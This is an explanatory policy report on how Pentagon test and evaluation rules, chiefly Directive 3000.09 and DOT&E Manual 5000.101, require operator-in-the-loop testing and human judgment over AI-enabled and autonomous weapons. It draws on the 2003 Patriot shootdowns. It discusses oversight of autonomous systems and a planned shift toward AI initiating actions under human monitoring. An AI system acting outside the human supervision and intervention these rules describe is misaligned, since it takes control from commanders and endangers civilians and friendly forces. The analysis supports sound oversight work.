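# Human-system integration in Pentagon test and evaluation guidance for AI

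## How the Pentagon tests systems and where the operator comes in

Human-system integration (HSI) means designing, developing and sustaining a system so that its users can do their tasks effectively, efficiently and safely. The US Department of Defense treats HSI as both a design discipline and something to test. Its rules call for trials in which military users operate the system, so that the results show how people and equipment perform together. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such trials harder to design because the software makes some of the operator's judgments, and the operator must notice when the software is wrong.

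Three documents set out most of what the department expects. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. A 2024 manual comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing; the abbreviation refers to both the official and the office. A 2024 framework comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues the department's guidance on testing AI. The three differ considerably in how binding they are, and all depend on the department's ordinary system for testing what it buys.

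### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers do developmental testing while they are designing and building a system. They look for faults and check whether the system meets its specifications, such as a radio's stated range or image software's ability to keep up with a video feed. Operational testing shows whether the system works in its mission when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code includes those users in its definition, which describes a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

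The Department of Defense's policy on such tests is *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Instruction 5000.98. Under it, each military department has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that plans and runs the tests. These agencies report directly to the chief of their service, which keeps them separate from the program managers whose systems they judge. The instruction also requires trained operators and allows the manufacturer's employees to take part only in roles they would fill once the system deploys. Tests with a crew of company engineers would not show how well soldiers can use the system.

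How firmly the rules insist on operators depends on the kind of event:

- An early operational assessment may consist of nothing more than an analysis of documents, models and early test data.
- An operational assessment can use a system that is not yet in production form, with trained units "to the maximum extent possible".
- Initial operational test and evaluation, the main test before full-rate production or full deployment, must put trained operators in dedicated field tests under realistic combat conditions.
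- Follow-on testing covers later changes to the system, its mission or the threat. DOT&E expects it to be more dynamic for AI-enabled systems that evolve after fielding.
- An operational demonstration serves programs on the faster "middle tier" route for prototypes and rapid fielding. If such a program goes straight into service, testers must run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test.

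Because the strictest requirement applies to a late test, a badly designed display can remain in a system for a long time before a soldier uses it. The department addresses this through integrated testing, in which operational testers also use data from developmental tests. According to Instruction 5000.98, realistic testing early on exposes problems while a redesign is still affordable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has called for revisions that would require ongoing input from end users.

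### DOT&E, the oversight list and the test strategy

The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. By law, the Director and the Director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director may give views to the Secretary without anyone's clearance. The office writes the policy for operational testing and monitors the tests, which the service agencies still run. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be given responsibility for it. DOT&E therefore has the most say over the human side of a system when changing the design is expensive, and it has had fewer staff since the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

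Operational testing gets much of its influence from a legal limit on production. Under section 4171 of Title 10, which Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* reproduces, a major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until initial operational testing is complete. Computer models, simulations or document analysis alone do not count as operational testing, according to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, so an early operational assessment done on paper does not meet the requirement.

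DOT&E approves tests only for programs on an oversight list that it manages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also uses the list for developmental testing. Major defense acquisition programs, a statutory category based largely on cost, belong on the list. DOT&E may add programs that could grow past the cost threshold, that attract strong interest from Congress or the department, or that provide a critical warfighting capability. The power to add programs for reasons other than cost is important for AI software, which can be cheap and still matter a great deal in combat.

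For a program on the list, operational testing cannot start until DOT&E has approved the test plan, the strategy behind it and the resources. DOT&E must also agree to any later changes to the plan. If the testers lose required data or never collect it, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. DOT&E then writes its own report and sends it to the Secretary's office, the defense committees of Congress and others. A program off the list must still test, but it does not need DOT&E's approval. The public cannot always tell whether a program is on the list, because the published list is unclassified and DOT&E notifies the responsible decision-makers directly about classified and sensitive programs.

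The test strategy commits a program to particular tests and to the money, people and ranges they need. The document is officially called a "test and evaluation master plan" or a "test and evaluation strategy", depending on the program. Its contents follow Manual 5000.100, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). The program manager charters a team to write it, and the team must include system users and specialists in HSI and behavior. The team matches each coming decision about the program, such as whether to begin production, with the data needed to make it. A measurement of crew workload that is left out of the strategy will probably have no budget, range time or crew.

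### What testers judge, and why accuracy is not enough

Operational testers mainly judge a system's effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. Suitability is the degree to which the military can field the system and keep it in use, and it covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, manpower and the human interface. The operator affects both. Because effectiveness is judged for the whole unit, a crew's mistakes count against it just as a broken antenna would. Under suitability, Manual 5000.100 requires HSI measures that include workload, usability, situational awareness (whether users grasp what is going on around them), capacity for responsible use, and user trust in the system.

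Suppose a program called a classifier labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. Its developers test it on images with known answers and find that it is nearly always right. One crew's screen shows only the label. After a long run of correct labels, the crew stops looking at the video, and nobody objects when the software mistakes a farm truck under a tarpaulin for a missile launcher. Another crew sees the label beside the image, gets a warning when the light is poor, and has trained on the mistakes the software tends to make, so it catches the error. Both crews use the same classifier with the same accuracy, so further testing on stored images would not have revealed the difference in how they performed.

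The second crew has calibrated trust, which means its reliance on the system matches how well the system performs in the current conditions. A tester who only asked the crews how much they trusted the software might well have rated the first crew higher.

HSI covers far more than such cases. Instruction 5000.98 describes it as an engineering process and a management effort across seven domains. One is human factors engineering, which fits equipment to the people who use it. The others deal with how many people a system needs, who they should be, how they train, whether the work harms their health, how well they survive an attack, and the conditions they live in. Whether a driver in winter clothing can reach the brake is an HSI question, but it doesn't involve human-machine teaming. Teaming is the special case in which person and machine share a goal, coordinate their actions, and each affect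 the situation. An example is a drone that alerts its pilot to a find and shifts its search when the pilot redirects it. Teaming needs its own tests because coordination can fail even when the person and the machine each do their part well.

In operator-in-the-loop testing, representative users operate the system, so the results measure people and machine together. The term describes how testers run a trial, not whether the fielded weapon will wait for a person's approval before it fires. Testers can use the method in developmental and operational tests, in a simulator or on a range. Before using simulated results in place of live data, they must validate the simulation and have it accredited for that use, unless DOT&E waives the accreditation.

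### Which documents bind a program

Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War, and its documents use both names. For instance, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) is a "DoW instruction" issued under the authority of a "DoD directive". The older documents remain in force. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs how the department makes its internal rules, defines issuances to include directives, instructions and manuals under either name.

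An issuance is an official document that sets or implements policy across the department. Two of the five types, temporary memorandums and administrative instructions for headquarters offices, play little part in testing. The other three differ in who approves them and what they may contain. The table lists them below statutes and above advisory documents.

| Document | Who approves it | What it does | Examples | Binding? |
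|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | Creates offices, duties and limits in law | Title 10, sections 139 and 4171 | Yes |
| Directive | Normally the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Sets policy, delegates authority, assigns responsibilities | 3000.09 | Yes |
| Instruction | A senior official such as DOT&E or an under secretary | Sets policy within that official's field; may add general procedures | 5000.98, 5000.95 | Yes |
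| Manual | The same officials, their principal deputies or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Gives detailed procedures for existing policy | 5000.100, 5000.101 | Yes |
| Guidebook | The issuing office | Advises on methods | The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI | No |
| Framework | The issuing office | Advises on concepts and measures | CDAO's 2024 framework | No |

A manual ranks below an instruction because it can only implement policy that a directive or instruction already contains, but it is still mandatory. A program on the oversight list needs DOT&E's approval to depart from Manual 5000.100. Guidebooks and frameworks are not issuances, and the issuance rules do not rank one against the other. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records the guidebook on AI in the same running list as binding instructions, so a reader has to check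 the type of document to know whether it is binding.

Of the three central texts, Directive 3000.09 and DOT&E's manual are binding on the programs within their scope, while CDAO's framework is only advisory. This difference follows the two offices' roles, since Instruction 5000.98 gives DOT&E the power to approve or hold up tests on its list, while CDAO "issues guidance, methodologies, and best practices".

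Manual 5000.101 is the manual for AI, but Instruction 5000.98 directs the test agencies to test AI-enabled systems in accordance with "DoDM 5000.97". This looks like a clerical error. As of July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list of manuals includes no manual with that number, and 5000.97 is the number of an instruction on digital engineering. Manual 5000.100, which ranks below Instruction 5000.98, cites 5000.101 correctly, so the intended reference is hardly in doubt.

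Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022), sets the department's HSI policy across acquisition. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for it. DOT&E's instruction and manual refer programs to it for human-centered design and for the HSI measures in a test strategy. In September 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list still showed 5000.95 and 5000.98 without amendment. It also showed the older Instruction 5000.89 on testing in general, although 5000.98 has replaced its content on operational and live-fire testing.

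Advisory measures can also become binding through a program's operational test plan. Testers must satisfy every requirement of an approved plan by the end of the event, including any measure the program took from CDAO's framework. The program's own test team makes the initial choice of measures. If the program is on the oversight list, DOT&E can also withhold approval until it considers the plan adequate.

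## Directive 3000.09: showing that operators can exercise judgment over force

The best-known rule in Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Whether anyone has to prove in a test that they can do so depends on the class of weapon.

### Which text is in force

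The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a November 2012 directive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and called for a review every year.

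No new directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, so the 2023 text may already be out of date. Congress is better placed than the public to know, because the defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon is also setting up a separate command for drones and other uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the main milestones from a November 30 memo, and a new Directive 3000.09 is not among them.

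The presidential memorandum gives only a rough idea of what a revision would contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for an updated directive that ensures respect for the chain of command. It contains no instruction to keep, change or drop the standard of human judgment, and nothing about interfaces or the proof officials need before fielding, so a revision could leave those provisions unchanged.

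The 2023 revision changed little for operators. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a set of ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for the approval process and a working group to help programs through it. Supporters told Breaking Defense that these additions made the policy easier to follow without imposing major new limits. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 definition has only "operator". A program still cannot satisfy the directive by giving the operator's role to software, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

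### Weapons inside and outside the directive

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, whether the force they apply is lethal or non-lethal. It covers armed drones with remote pilots and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance and anything that is not a weapon system.

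The directive excludes non-weapons, which leaves out much of military AI. Suppose the vehicle classifier described earlier runs on video from an unarmed drone, and an artillery unit fires based on its labels. An error by the classifier could lead to a farmer's death, but the directive would not cover the classifier because it is not a weapon. Targeting aids such as the Maven Smart System are near this boundary. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would move the boundary by having the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

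For weapons within its scope, the directive's categories depend on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. Selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Keeps the decision on which targets to engage, while the weapon may track them, time the shot or home in |
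| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | The weapon needs no further intervention |

The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator uses it. If the operator sends it against one column of tanks on a road, the operator has chosen what the directive calls a "specific target group", so the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to find and hit any tank of a given model, the missile selects the target, so it is autonomous. The glossary states that a model of tank or aircraft is too general to count as a specific group.

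The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, even if its software could do more. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to weapons capable of full autonomy that the military fields as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Combatant commanders, who direct operations in the field, must use each weapon in keeping with its approval, its testing and its operators' training. They need approval from top officials to use a weapon outside the uses that exempt it from senior review. These rules are an important safeguard for the weapons Tan describes, but they work only if crews under pressure keep to limits that the software would let them cross. Tests of these weapons should therefore put crews under that pressure.

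### What operators must understand and be able to do

Paragraph 1.2.a(3) of the directive sets three requirements for the interface of every covered weapon, with the stated purpose of letting operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets:

- Trained operators must readily understand it. The directive gives the example of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
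- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

A tester could turn each of these into a task. The tester could ask operators, at random moments in a mission, what the weapon is about to do and whether it is waiting for them. Other tasks could have operators report which mode the weapon is in after an unannounced change, or shut down one function while a second alarm is sounding. The directive leaves the choice of tasks and the standard for passing them to others.

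All three requirements concern the operator's understanding of the machine, but none covers the software's confidence in identifying a target or the conditions in which it tends to make errors. The crew in the earlier example, whose screen showed only a label, might have had an interface that met all three, since the crew knew what the classifier was doing and could turn it off. Elsewhere the policy calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This comes closer to covering those gaps, but the relevant personnel may be engineers or investigators rather than the crew.

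The directive fills some of this gap through training. Paragraph 2.9.b requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to design interfaces to the standard above. They must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapon with care under its safety rules, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Finally, they must establish and periodically review training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

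This last duty is the closest the directive comes to calibrated trust. A crew that has learned that its classifier confuses tarpaulins with launchers has a reason to look at the picture as well as the label. The certificate, however, records only that operators received training. The directive does not require the service to measure how well they then perform with the weapon, and a crew that has completed a course on the limits of its software may still miss the error when tired.

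These duties apply to a cheap semi-autonomous munition as much as to an autonomous aircraft, whether or not the system is on the oversight list.

### Testing rules that never mention operators

The directive's testing rules, in Section 3, apply to programs on any acquisition route, whether or not they are on the oversight list, so small or fast-moving programs are not exempt.

Every covered weapon must go through verification and validation of its hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. This work must include analysis of unanticipated behavior and repeated cyber tests. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data.

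Testing continues after the initial operational test. DOT&E directs the collection of data from the system, and engineers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, such as an added search mode, that state needs its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. The service that owns the system must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests.

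Section 3 does not contain the words "operator", "interface" or "human". Read alone, it supports a skeptical reading of the directive. In this reading, the directive requires thorough tests of the weapon but leaves it to the senior review to establish that operators can exercise judgment over force, and many weapons are exempt from that review.

Other parts of the directive weaken that reading but don't rule it out. One of Section 3's stated aims is to minimize failures, and the glossary's causes of failure include "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction". A program that tests only for software faults leaves out causes listed in the directive. The policy section also says that testing, together with training and doctrine, must give confidence that the weapon completes engagements as its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or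 get more input from the operator. Either behavior is hard to check without someone in the operator's role. Operational testing, as defined in law, also involves typical military users.

Operators therefore belong in these tests, but outside the senior review, the directive does not explicitly require testing to show that they can exercise judgment. A service could run a realistic trial with a trained crew and record the hits and misses without checking whether the crew would have stopped a bad shot. DOT&E's manual on AI narrows this gap with a list of human-machine measures.

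### The senior review and its exemptions

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for fielding. A working group from offices across the Pentagon, including DOT&E and CDAO, supports the officials.

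The proof they need becomes firmer between the two decisions.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it |
| Interface | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
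| Training | No separate check | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance, effectiveness and suitability, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimizes them | Safety and cyber protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
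| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive's clearest requirement for proof about people is the phrase "have been demonstrated" in paragraph 4.1.d(1). It covers the interface, doctrine and training together, which is sensible because a good display may not make up for poor crew training. The paragraph does not specify what counts as a demonstration, and the clause on testing is separate, two items later, so a program might offer an exercise, a simulation or an expert's analysis as evidence about human judgment. The reviewing officials would decide whether that was enough.

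Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. These include "fire and forget" homing missiles.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets.
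- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

A weapon covered by an earlier approval also needs no new review, unless changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what the officials approved.

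The exemption for supervised defenses makes military sense because a crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and the targets are objects rather than people. But an operator with only seconds to notice that an engagement is wrong may fail to stop most mistaken engagements, despite having the power to. The weapons that put the most strain on human judgment can therefore be fielded without the check that requires showing that operators can exercise it.

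The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires exempt programs to document why they need no senior review, both before development and before fielding. The working group will advise on whether a weapon needs the review only if the service or agency asks, so the organization that wants the weapon largely makes the first judgment about an exemption.

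Exempt weapons go through the ordinary approvals, which the Pentagon has been speeding up for defenses against drones. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones would usually fit the exemption for local defense. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. The memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also includes a provision that favors operators, under which buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if they can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions.

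### The waiver and the missing thresholds

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver.

The waiver in paragraph 4.2 covers only the requirements of the review section and of the paragraph that makes review compulsory. It does not extend to the interface rules, the operator training, the legal review that each service must arrange, or the tests in Section 3. A weapon fielded quickly under a waiver would still need an interface that its operators understand and certification that they have been trained, but it would not get the independent check that these things had been done well.

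Congress has since made waivers easier to trace. Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state the expected duration. The notice goes to the committees and is not necessarily public. A separate law requires annual reports to the same committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

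The directive sets no numerical standards, such as a maximum rate of mistaken engagements, a minimum time for an operator to intervene or a score that a crew must reach. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those thresholds concern "the performance of autonomy", however, so they would not show how well a crew performs with the software.

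Numerical standards fit poorly in a department-wide policy, because an acceptable error rate for a device that disables an engine would be too high for a missile, and new technology would soon make any number outdated. But without them, someone has to set a standard for each program later. If the program's own team does so after seeing early results, it can choose one that the weapon already meets.

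### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defense. The board attributed the incident to a combination of the software's broad criteria for recognizing such missiles, a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment, the battery's poor communications with the wider network, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

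The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to allow it.

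John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' role in these events for the Army and traced the problems to earlier decisions about design and training. Developers had automated one task after another without working out what the crew would still have to do. Training relied on routine drills, which gave soldiers little practice at recognizing when the software had misread a situation. The Army had made them supervise an automatic system without giving them the expertise to overrule it.

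A new weapon with Patriot's job might well avoid the senior review today. In an automatic mode that its crew could interrupt, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the directive exempts such weapons when they are used for static defense of installations or to defend crewed platforms. A battery guarding an air base against missiles would fit the exemption, so no top official would have to verify a demonstration of human judgment before fielding. It is less clear whether a battery protecting troops on the move would qualify, because defending an advancing column is not obviously either kind of defense.

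The other provisions would still apply, though the interface rules might have made little difference to the Tornado in 2003. A display can be easy to understand, report the system's status correctly and offer a clear way to stop, yet still show an aircraft as a missile. The duty to teach operators the limits of the weapon's autonomy is much closer to the problems the inquiries found, since it would cover the software's known classification errors and the conditions that cause them. Section 3 would require realistic tests, and under the glossary a false classification that a crew accepts would count as a failure. DOT&E would also have to approve the operational test plan, because a system of this size would be a major program.

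Even so, the directive does not specifically require a trial in which the software misclassifies a friendly aircraft and testers count how many crews hold their fire. That would be the most direct test of what went wrong over Iraq, but the people who write and approve the test plan decide whether to include it.

### The dispute over "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defenders of the standard point to the variety of weapons it must fit. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" and argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, domain of warfare or function. A drone crew watching one truck may have several minutes to decide, while a ship's crew facing a salvo may have to decide beforehand, by putting the defenses into automatic mode when an attack looks likely. If the rule required a person to approve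 every shot, the crew might not be able to fire fast enough to save the ship.

On this account, judgment is also broader than manual control and includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Basumallik and colleagues cite an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The government has also argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

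Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, rejects the directive's standard as too weak. Control and judgment differ partly in timing. A commander who launches a weapon at noon can judge the area, the likely targets and the risk to civilians at that time. If the weapon selects a target at three o'clock, after a convoy of refugees has arrived, the commander's judgment did not account for them. The directive's limits on time and area reduce this problem, but how strict they are depends on what commanders and operators intend. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, citing concerns that include accountability and whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians.

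The defenders are right that no single level of human involvement would work for all weapons, but that does not explain why the level for a particular weapon should stay undefined once its mission is known. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. This is a problem for testers, who need to know before a trial whether success means that the operator checked each target, vetoed the bad ones or made a sound decision to switch the weapon on. Each would need a different test, and a weapon could pass one and fail another.

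A Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting principles that the military approved in April 2026. Under these principles, systems in which a person initiates actions would give way to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, subject to review unless an exemption applies, so the department could change the practice the official described without amending the directive.

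Congress may settle some of this by statute. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense act that would write both the standard and the existing review process into law. Liang reports that it would also add detail to the standard, requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. Testers can check most of these requirements with a crew at the controls. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. The Senate text would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's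 funding by two-thirds.

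## The operational test manual for AI: what DOT&E requires of human-machine testing

DOT&E's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, applies whether or not the system is a weapon, so it covers many systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, such as the vehicle classifier on an unarmed drone. It also covers every acquisition route, special access programs and unusual cases such as missile defense. Of the binding documents described so far, it gives the most detail on what operational testers should learn about people working with AI.

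The manual took effect on December 9, 2024. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it under that date, with no amendments. Webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information center for software and cybersecurity, place it among the documents that say what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual fits that description because it lists subjects for testers to evaluate and seldom describes a method.

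### Which kinds of AI it covers

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer. The vehicle classifier is a typical case. People label thousands of images, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. According to the manual, operational test procedures are most mature for this kind of AI.

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, for example when learning to steer a drone in a simulator. Generative AI, which the military already uses, produces new text, images or code. Both are hard to score against an answer key. For example, an intelligence summary can have many acceptable versions, and its worst fault may be a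 missing sentence.

The exclusion removes the manual's human-machine requirements along with its technical ones. This matters because an operator may find a fluent but false paragraph harder to catch than a wrong label beside a picture. But programs that use generative AI still need operational tests, and Manual 5000.100, on test strategies, has no similar exclusion, so the test strategy for a chatbot must include measures of user workload, situational awareness and trust.

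The manual excludes generative AI, but this exclusion is hard to apply to systems that mix several kinds of AI. For example, the manual has no rule for a case where the vehicle classifier passes its labels to a language model, which writes a summary for the commander. On one reading, the manual's human-machine items would apply to the labels but not the summary, even though the same officer reads both on one screen. The manual also lists "hallucinations" among the problems that test plans must take into account, although they are mainly a fault of generative AI. Its glossary defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

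### What testers must do and what they may do

Over a system's life, Manual 5000.101 requires a data plan, tests of the AI model, and tests of the model inside the complete system. Its requirements for the complete system are much stricter than those for the model alone.

Testers must do some testing of the model alone, but they can choose the steps. These "may include" tracking its bias and instability during training or matching its capabilities to the needs of the mission. Tests of the complete system "must include" everything on a different list. The first item is an evaluation of how the model interacts with the other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. The list also includes the consequences of possible errors and any unexpected behavior that emerges as the parts work together.

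A program could therefore comply without a separate study of how its model behaved in training, but model scores alone would not be enough, however good they were. The manual also says that testing will vary with the model's role and its place in the operators' work, so a program has some room to argue that its evaluation of the human-machine team can be brief.

Paragraph 4.1.a(7) requires the test strategy to "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy". It does not specify what that evaluation strategy should cover, how many crews should take part or what they should do. A program could meet the wording with a full design for crewed trials or with a page that promises a questionnaire. For programs on the oversight list, DOT&E can reject such a page when it reviews the test strategy.

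The paragraph also does not specify how early or how often users must take part. GAO's recommendations on end-user input would do more to settle this, but the Navy rejected one that called for formalizing ongoing user input in its test strategies and plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Navy argued that existing policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators when they define mission tasks and measures. This was the only one of GAO's 13 recommendations that the department rejected outright.

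The manual requires the strategy to explain how simulation will support tests of HSI and human-machine teaming, as well as tests of rare and dangerous conditions. It describes a mix of "live, virtual, constructive" methods. In live testing, people operate real equipment. In virtual testing, they operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In constructive testing, the people are simulated too.

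Programs must plan for HSI in relevant simulations. But when they check whether a mixed environment is realistic enough, the manual directs them to focus on how accurately it represents the system's performance and surroundings. That focus leaves out the behavior of the simulated people. A constructive model in which every operator notices an alarm within two seconds could overstate a crew's performance, even if its trucks, weather and radio links are accurate.

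Testers must also automate as much of their functional, regression, performance and security testing as they can. (Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that worked before.) A computer can repeat all four kinds of test overnight after each software update, but trials with soldiers have to be scheduled. A program that updates its model every few weeks may therefore end up with far more evidence about the software than about the crew.

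### The eight human-machine items

Paragraph 3.3.a requires operational test agencies to collect the data they need to judge effectiveness and suitability. For AI-enabled systems, the evaluation of "human-machine integration" must inform those judgments. The paragraph lists eight items under that heading as a minimum, introducing them with "including, but not limited to".

Consider a convoy of uncrewed supply trucks that two soldiers supervise from the lead vehicle. The items, lettered as in the manual, would call for evidence such as the following:

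- (a) Tasks. Testers need a detailed understanding of what the system is meant to do, how it does it and what might prevent it from succeeding. Here the manual counts the human as part of the system. For each step of a night delivery, testers could record whether the software or a soldier acts, then compare the record with the designers' plan.
- (b) Usability, which includes the interface and how easy it is to use. Soldiers wearing gloves in a moving vehicle could reroute a truck while testers count wrong inputs and measure the time taken.
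- (c) Accuracy, response time and workload. Testers could count completed moves and moves that nobody ordered, measure the delay between a stop command and the truck's response, and find out how many trucks the software can manage before it slows down.
- (d) The user's ability to predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it should work well. Testers could pause the exercise as a truck nears a flooded crossing, ask the soldiers what it will do, and compare their answers with what happens.
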